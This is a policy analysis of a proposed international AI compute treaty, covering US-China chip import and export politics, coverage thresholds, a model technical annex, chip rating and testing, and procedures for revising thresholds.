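China has kept out many of the chips that Washington was willing to sell. It blocked imports of the H20. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, notes that within weeks of the H200's approval, Trump's adviser David Sacks said China was rejecting that chip as well. By August, Beijing was issuing import licences case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the United States had licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but Beijing required most of them to stay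 outside the mainland.

About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Their combined computing power is about two-thirds of what Huawei will produce in the whole year. Chinese officials had reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should give priority to Chinese processors for running models. Beijing's restrictions depend on a chip's maker and intended use, whereas the US rules depend on its speed.

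McGuire thinks China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. That was a reasonable reading in December 2025, when Washington had just approved the H200, but it fits the following year less well, because Beijing held back the H200 too, while the price of an eight-chip H200 server roughly tripled. AsiaOne attributes the delay to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on American technology. If that is right, China will give up much computing power in the short term to protect its own industry, and an offer of American chips will be worth less in a negotiation than one would expect from their price.

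Chinese companies are also buying chips below the threshold. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a less powerful Nvidia product that complies with US export rules. Even if each card had a TPP of only 2,000, their combined TPP would equal that of about 380,000 H100s.

Official Chinese statements leave room for a treaty without endorsing one. After the heads of several American AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticised fear-mongering and "vicious competition" in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). A day later, in Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), Guo called for safeguards to stop AI from getting out of control, and said that no country or company could find effective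 solutions alone and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. In November another spokesperson, Mao Ning, objected to American "discriminatory lists" in Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). Neither spokesperson took a position on a training cap or a chip threshold in these statements.

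China and the United States could raise the subject at their dialogue on AI in November. They scheduled it at their September summit, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). The reported agenda covers AI incidents, risks and benefits, and does not mention chips.

### Making a common number acceptable

The US thresholds are a natural starting point because engineers and lawyers already know how to apply them, but the United States wrote them to hold China back. McGuire says that the controls aim to maximise the American advantage over China, and that they began as a ban on chips at least as good as the A100, an American product from 2020. A Chinese negotiator who accepted the 4,800 threshold would seem to be accepting the controls themselves, even though the density tests that come with it favour Chinese factories.

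Neutral units would help a little, because the H100-equivalent is named after a chip whose sale to China the United States restricts. A treaty could express MIRI's limit of 16 H100s as 15.8 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second.

A count of raw operations would put Nvidia's B300 at 17 times Huawei's 910C, compared with 4.3 times under TPP, the American formula, because the 910C has no circuits for the shortest number formats. A unit that seems fairer can therefore widen the measured gap between the two sides' chips. Deriving the threshold from the training cap would be more convincing, because each side could check the assumptions and neither would have to defend a threshold based on the other's old products.

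It matters more that a treaty would apply to both sides. Export controls restrict Chinese buyers, whereas a treaty would require American companies to declare their chips and admit inspectors on the same terms as Chinese companies. Because American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, inspectors would mainly visit them. Applying the rules to both sides is the best answer to the charge of discrimination, but it may also be the hardest part of the treaty to get through the US Senate.

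A joint technical body could settle disputes that can't be resolved from data sheets. Huawei advertises links of 1.0 TB/s per chip in its SuperPoD, slightly faster than the 0.9 TB/s in Nvidia's Blackwell racks. But Epoch AI explains that Huawei's figure is the rate at which a chip can send data into a shared network, where traffic to distant chips may slow down. Nvidia's is a speed that every chip in the rack can sustain at once. An interconnect test that used the advertised figures would rate Huawei's system too highly.

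Scher and colleagues propose an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, with a technical body to coordinate verification. Two members can agree faster than 190, and these two have most of the leverage. However, Brazil or Malaysia would then be bound by numbers set by other states, which is what China objects to now. The council would also fit poorly with China's preference for the United Nations. A UN treaty that delegated the ratings to a small expert body might satisfy both concerns, though it would take longer to negotiate.

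### The bargaining options

**Equal lines** would give every state the same thresholds and training cap. No government would have to sign a document that ranked it below another, and inspectors would have one rule to apply. The cap would limit training equally in practice, because a company with a million chips could not train a larger model than a company with a thousand.

Equal rules would leave the existing, unequal stocks of chips in place. American companies could run permitted models on at least 14 million H100-equivalents, and Chinese companies on about one million. The gap would matter even more if the treaty collapsed. If each country could somehow use all of these chips together, at half utilisation in FP8, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 20 hours on the American stock and about 12 days on the Chinese stock. Beijing might reasonably see an equal threshold as a way to freeze the American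 lead.

**Unequal ceilings** would cap each country's total TPP, much as the naval treaties capped tonnage. Of the four options, only this one directly limits how fast a state could break out of the treaty. Ceilings based on current holdings would not require any country to dismantle chips, but they would fix a ratio of about 14 to 1. A rising power that accepts an inferior ratio tends to resent it, as Japan did. A more equal ratio would require American companies to give up hardware worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

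The parties would also have to decide which country's allowance a chip counts toward. The United States planned to sell the United Arab Emirates 35,000 GB300 chips, equal to about 120,000 H100s. If chips counted toward the allowance of the country where they were located, American companies could build abroad under other countries' allowances. If they counted toward the owner's country instead, a host country could have huge data centres on its territory and no allowance of its own.

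China or smaller states might instead ask for phased entry, with later deadlines or a higher threshold for the first few years. By the usual measure of competition, the United States could be generous, because Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. A delay would also let poorer states train inspectors before they had to report anything.

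Under a strict cap, however, the number of exempt chips matters rather than their share of the total. One per cent of Nvidia's output in 2028 is about a million H100-equivalents, and 32 H100s can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. A grace period would also encourage those it covers to build as many chips as possible before it ended. Phasing in fees, staffing and routine inspections is therefore much safer than phasing in the duty to declare chips.

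**Compensation or shared access** would reward states for accepting limits. Scher and colleagues suggest offering security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with sanctions for states that still refuse. This approach suits countries that want to use AI and have no plans to make chips. For example, a hospital system in Brazil gains more from reliable access to a good model than from the right to own an unmonitored cluster.

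The offer is less attractive to China, since it has been turning away chips it could buy. A supplier can also withdraw access, and Washington's policy changes since 2025 have made that risk obvious. Jointly run data centres in a third country might reduce that risk. American critics would object that the offer gives China too much computing power. McGuire calculates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could make in any year before 2028 or 2029. Monitoring would answer much of this objection while the treaty lasted, but if the treaty ended, China would keep any chips on its own territory.

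A workable bargain would probably set the same registration and training thresholds for every state, since any exemption from them creates a place to hide a forbidden training run. It would probably limit unequal treatment to money, inspection deadlines and access. China might accept a permanent American lead in hardware more easily if the treaty protected its right to keep designing and making its own declared chips.

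### Taiwan and producers outside the treaty

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced logic chips in Taiwan, which could not sign a UN treaty because China claims it as its territory and most states do not recognise it as a country. Taiwan and the United States would reject an arrangement in which China signed on Taiwan's behalf, and China would withdraw if Taiwan signed as a state.

Other agreements have worked around this problem. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory". Although Taiwan is not a member state of the IAEA, the agency inspects its nuclear facilities under an arrangement that also involves the United States. A compute treaty could likewise refer to territories and facilities instead of states, and declare that taking part does not affect anyone's legal status. The treaty body could then sign a separate agreement with the authorities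 in Taiwan or with TSMC.

The parties could also constrain a producer outside the treaty. They could refuse to import or install any accelerator without a production record that the treaty body accepts, which would close most of the market to unreported chips. They could withhold lithography machines, spare parts and design software. These measures would work well against a company like TSMC, whose largest customers are American and whose most important machines are Dutch, but badly against a state that made chips for its own use.

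US law already restricts what TSMC may make for Chinese customers, but according to McGuire, TSMC illicitly made nearly 3 million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. At two dies per chip, that is enough for almost 1.5 million 910Cs, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which is more than Huawei's expected output for 2026. China would also have reason to distrust an arrangement that relied on American enforcement, since it could not check what TSMC made for American customers. American and Chinese inspectors would both need access to TSMC's production records, and Taiwan would have to decide whether it could let Chinese officials in.

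The chips in Hong Kong raise the same question on a smaller scale. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so Washington counts those H200s as exported, but Beijing has not let them into the mainland. Unless the treaty requires whoever physically holds a chip to declare it, each government could say that all 600,000 were the other's responsibility.

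## Drafting the definition, testing chips and revising the threshold

A treaty could settle the Hong Kong question in one line of its technical annex by requiring whoever physically holds a covered chip to declare it. The rest of the annex is harder to write. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes building treaty safeguards into AI chips, lists definitions that governments would have to agree on. These include which chips matter for AI, whether consumer GPUs need an exemption, which clusters of exempt chips need oversight, and what counts as a "data center." The paper leaves these questions open because the answers depend on the treaty's goals.

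### A model annex

The clauses in italics and all their numbers are illustrative. They assume a training cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, which implied a coverage threshold of about 1,700 TPP against a violator with 10,000 undeclared chips.

1. **Rating rule.** *A chip's rating is its highest dense TPP in any number format, at the highest speed the hardware can reach.* US rules use the highest speed the maker claims, so a maker could lower a rating by claiming less.

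2. **Coverage threshold.** *The treaty covers any chip rated 1,600 or more, and any chip rated 500 or more that reads its memory at 2,000 GB/s or faster. Whoever holds a covered chip declares it.* Passing either test is enough. There is no density test, because it would favour chips from older factories.

3. **Cluster threshold.** *Chips with a combined rating above 1 million must be in a monitored facility if one owner keeps them in one building, or if they work on the same job under any owners. Laptops and phones count only if they share a job.* One million is about 63 H100s, which would need five years to reach the cap in FP8 at half utilisation.

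4. **Limit on exempt holdings.** *An owner whose uncovered chips rated 500 or more total over 1 million, across all sites and subsidiaries, must declare them all. Sellers report any customer who buys more than 50,000 in a year.* Someone collecting 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 160 front companies. A gamer would have to buy ten RTX 4090s in a year to appear in a report.

5. **Named list.** *The technical body publishes a list of chips and their ratings. A new product made from a listed die takes the listed rating until the body gives it another.* Customs officers can then look up a chip by name.

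6. **Exclusions.** *Clause 2 does not apply to a chip rated below 8,000 with at most 32 GB of memory and links totalling less than 200 GB/s, or to a general-purpose CPU rated below 4,800.* This keeps today's gaming cards off the register without asking how anyone markets them. It also lets out the L4, a slow data-centre card, until an owner has 517 of them.

7. **Doubtful cases.** *If it is unclear whether a new chip meets clause 2, the chip counts as covered until the technical body decides, which it must do within 30 days.* The maker can still sell the chip in the meantime, but buyers have to declare it.

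The exclusions would be dangerous without clauses 3 and 4, because ten thousand cards rated just under 8,000, running in FP16 at 30% utilisation, could do nearly five times the capped amount of training in a year.

The time limit in clause 7 has some precedent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2023) says that exporters using the lighter procedure for chips near the US thresholds can expect an answer within 25 days. The bureau declined to publish a list of eligible chips because its decision also depends on the buyer, the use and the quantity. Registration under clause 2 depends only on the chip, so a treaty body could publish its list.

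Drafters should test their wording on a few real chips before adopting it. Under one paragraph of the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 entry, factories must presume that a chip falls under the strict category if its transistor count is below the limit. But the bureau says in its explanation of the rule that the presumption is for chips above the limit.

### Establishing a chip's rating

The maker's declaration comes first. Some makers already publish export ratings. AMD (2026), for example, lists its server processors in weighted teraflops, the unit that governments use for computers. The equivalent document for Ryzen processors (AMD, 2026) gives the unit as *millions* of weighted teraflops, which must be a mistake. AMD declines to guarantee that the figures are accurate. A treaty would need to require makers to guarantee their declarations and to penalize false ones.

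The January 2026 rule for chip sales to China is a good model for a treaty's declarations. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, the capacity of the memory in its package, and its power consumption at maximum TPP. A laboratory can check the power figure, and a chip that draws far less than similar chips may have circuits switched off. The rule also prevents a maker from hiding memory bandwidth by relabelling it, because any connection to separate memory chips that the maker leaves out of the interconnect figure must count towards memory bandwidth. But neither bandwidth figure includes memory on the processor itself, so a treaty would need another entry for chips like the Groq 3 LPU, which keep a model in that memory.

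**Measuring the die** is a way to check the declaration. In 2025 the bureau stopped relying on designers' own figures because designers might misrepresent their chips. Contracts can also forbid a factory from analysing the design file, so the bureau turned to transistor counts estimated from the die's area. Its earlier warning sign, a count above 50 billion transistors, had missed some chips that met its thresholds.

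A treaty laboratory could make the same estimate by opening the package. Huawei's Ascend 950 has about 800 mm² of logic, enough for roughly 90 billion transistors on SMIC's best process. That count does not establish the chip's TPP, but if Huawei declared a TPP of only 1,500, it would have to explain why the chip had so much logic. The laboratory would also have to look inside stacked chips, because the bureau counts the area of every logic layer.

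**Benchmark runs** measure how quickly the chip multiplies large dense matrices in each number format. They can prove that a declaration is too low but not that it is correct. If a chip declared at 1,500 completes 100 trillion FP16 operations per second, its rating is at least 1,600. If it completes only 90 trillion, the chip may really be that slow, or the test software may have left part of it idle. The laboratory should therefore use the maker's best software as well as its own, and raise the clock speed and power until the chip becomes unstable.

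The January 2026 rule already requires an independent laboratory to test chips before each export. The laboratory chooses a sample from the batch and certifies that the chips do not exceed the declared figures. It must have no financial interest in the sale beyond its testing fee. The rule requires a "representative" sample but does not set its size. If one in ten chips in a large batch is faster than declared, a laboratory must test 29 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

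Two features of the American system would not suit a treaty. The exporter chooses the laboratory and presumably pays it, so a strict laboratory might lose customers. The laboratory must also have its headquarters in the United States and test the chips there, and the bureau can disqualify it at any time for any reason. China would be unlikely to accept these conditions. A treaty body could pay for the tests itself and send samples from the same batch to one American and one Chinese laboratory. The higher result would stand unless a joint test showed it was wrong.

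### Hard cases of classification

A maker can sell a fast chip as a slow one by limiting it with firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. US rules deal with this by controlling the key that removes the limit, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) clarified these controls in December 2024. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions on Semiconductors and Advanced Computing* (2024), hardware that needs a software key counts as a new export each time someone supplies a key to a user. Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S. Export Controls on Software License Keys* explains that the key falls under the software entry that corresponds to the hardware.

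This works when the government wants to stop its own companies from supplying keys. Under a treaty, the government itself might want the chips unlocked, and it could send a key to a secret site without moving any hardware. Inspectors could not rely on the chip to reveal this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the counters in current chips were built for debugging and that firmware can access them. The annex should therefore rate a chip at its unlocked speed. A chip declared at 1,500 that runs reliably with a 25% faster clock would be rated at 1,875.

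**Disabled units** are left out of a chip's rating only if the maker has physically cut them off and a laboratory has tried and failed to restore them. Counting them would raise the H100's rating by 9% and that of its cheaper version by 26%.

**New number formats** can make the TPP formula ambiguous. Nvidia's 4-bit format adds a shared 8-bit scaling factor to every 16 numbers, or half a bit per number. Counting that half bit would raise the B300's rating from 54,000 to 60,750. A chip for networks whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1 is harder to rate. It can add and subtract instead of multiplying, so its maker could argue that it performs no multiply-accumulates and has a TPP of zero. The technical body should rate such a chip by comparing its speed on a standard network with that of a chip on the list. Until it does, clause 7 applies.

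**Several chips in one package** get a single rating for their combined TPP. But the manufacturer may not know what will happen to a die after it leaves the factory. The bureau warned that a customer could order dies just below the warning level and have another company package them into a product above the threshold. A treaty would need to record dies at the factory and rate them again after packaging. Scher and colleagues would monitor both stages, along with the production of high-bandwidth memory.

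**Broken and retired chips** stay on the register in the MIRI draft until the technical body certifies their destruction. Owners cannot destroy chips without supervision, or salvage and sell their parts without permission. Without these rules, which seem heavy-handed for scrap, the technical body would have to take the owner's word that a chip was broken. If 2% of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation failed each year, owners could then remove 320,000 a year from the register by calling them broken. To spare inspectors constant trips, owners could store dead chips under seal and have them destroyed in batches.

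### Ways to revise the threshold

A fixed schedule gives chipmakers the most certainty. The bureau's 2025 entry has one for the transistor count below which a factory or packaging company can clear a chip that has no high-bandwidth memory. The limit is 30 billion at first, 35 billion for exports completed in 2027, and 40 billion from 2029. The text gives no figure for 2028. Presumably 35 billion still applies, but a company planning a product for that year would need to confirm that. Even a well-drafted schedule depends on a forecast, and estimates of algorithmic progress range from threefold to 60-fold a year.

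A formula for revising the threshold can use observed changes instead of forecasts. The EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, allows updates to its threshold but has no formula for them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* criticises the lack of a formula because the training compute of frontier systems has been doubling about every six months. It cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically. At that growth rate, frontier training compute would also increase tenfold in about 20 months.

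A formula tied to the frontier makes sense for a law aimed at the largest developers. Under a fixed training cap, it would move the threshold the wrong way, so the drafters could tie the formula to algorithms instead. In the MIRI draft, the technical body can test models that developers train legally, which would show how much compute a given level of ability requires. If that amount fell to a third in a year, the formula would cut the threshold from 1,600 to about 530. But this measurement is too uncertain to put millions of chips on a register automatically, so it would be better to use the result to trigger a review.

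A technical body with emergency powers can act fastest. Under the MIRI draft, the body's director-general can immediately change the training limits, the size of a covered cluster or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and each council member has a veto.

This power does not extend to the definition of an AI chip, which the body can change only through the ordinary procedure. An emergency change also lasts only thirty days, while states have to update the register only every 90 days, so the change could expire without appearing in it. An annex could let the director-general add a single product to the named list and require its holders to declare it within ten days. Even if the maker's government then vetoed the listing, the other parties would know where the chips were.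 A month matters because Nvidia alone is making nearly half a million accelerators a month in 2026.

The veto also makes the treaty hard to weaken, which Scher and colleagues consider an advantage. They plan a full review conference every three years and acknowledge that this may be too slow. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, it would fall 27-fold between conferences. Routine changes to technical rules can happen faster. The United States put the Wassenaar Arrangement's 2005 formula for rating computers into force within about four months (Federal Register, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, 2006).

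Chipmakers will object to quick changes because a chip takes years to design. They have a strong case when a rule can close a market, as export controls can, but registration costs them much less. The treaty could therefore require a yearly review of the general thresholds, with a year's notice of any change, and reserve the emergency power for individual products.

### When the threshold drops below chips already sold

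Lowering the threshold would cover chips that people had legally bought without declaring. Export rules usually make allowances only for goods in transit. Under the bureau's January 2025 rule, for example, shipments already on their way on 31 January could continue if they arrived by 3 March. A treaty also has to deal with chips that have been in use for years.

Data centres keep inventories, so their operators could add the older chips at the next 90-day update. Private owners may not know their chips' ratings, so it would be more practical to wait until they sell a chip and have the dealer record the sale. Their chips would still count towards the cluster threshold and the limit on holdings. The treaty should also rule out punishing anyone for having bought an undeclared chip while that was legal. Otherwise, an owner who missed the deadline would have a reason to hide the chip.

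A year's notice would give a cheater a year to stockpile the affected chips. To prevent this, sellers could start recording sales of those chips on the day the technical body announces the change. Buyers would still have the full year to prepare for inspections.

### Signs that the threshold is failing

| Sign | How to detect it | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Products bunch beneath the threshold | Compare the number of new chips rated up to 10% below it with the number up to 10% above | Add the suspicious chips to the named list |
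| Buyers collect exempt chips | Look for large orders, and for repeated orders that stop just short of 50,000 TPP | Ask what the chips are for, then visit |
| Inspections fall behind | Track overdue visits and chips still waiting for a rating | Postpone visits to the smallest sites |
| Small legal models match older, larger ones | Test models trained below the cap | Review the cap and all the thresholds |

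Some makers will design chips just below the threshold to spare their customers the paperwork, so bunching there is not always a sign of cheating. The technical body should look first at chips with fast links and few ordinary customers. Lowering the threshold should not be the first response, because designers would aim just below the new one. If several makers find the same way around the definition, as with slow links under the 2022 rule, the parties need to change the test itself.

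Bulk purchases call for a similar judgement, because a games studio may have a good reason to buy 300 graphics cards. If several new companies with the same address or funding each buy just under the reporting level, the technical body should count their holdings as one owner's. If most reported purchases turn out to be innocent, the body can raise the reporting level without changing which chips the treaty covers.

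A backlog of applications can weaken a rule even if no one decides to relax it. The United States had planned to tighten its vetting of chip designers from allied countries on 13 April 2026. Less than a week before that date, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to 31 December. S&P Global reported that the bureau needed more time to process applications. It quoted Kevin Wolf, a former export official, as saying that allied designers no longer had to worry about their status expiring after 180 days. The delay gave companies certainty but put off the stricter checks by more than eight months.

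A treaty body with the same problem would come under pressure to raise the coverage threshold, but it should first find out what is causing the delay. If inspectors are spending their time on small sites that could not reach the cap for years, visiting those sites less often would solve the problem, and the chips could stay on the register. If the delay is at the laboratories, new chips can remain covered under clause 7 while they wait to be tested. Raising the threshold makes sense only if nobody could gather enough of the newly exempt chips to exceed the cap without being noticed.
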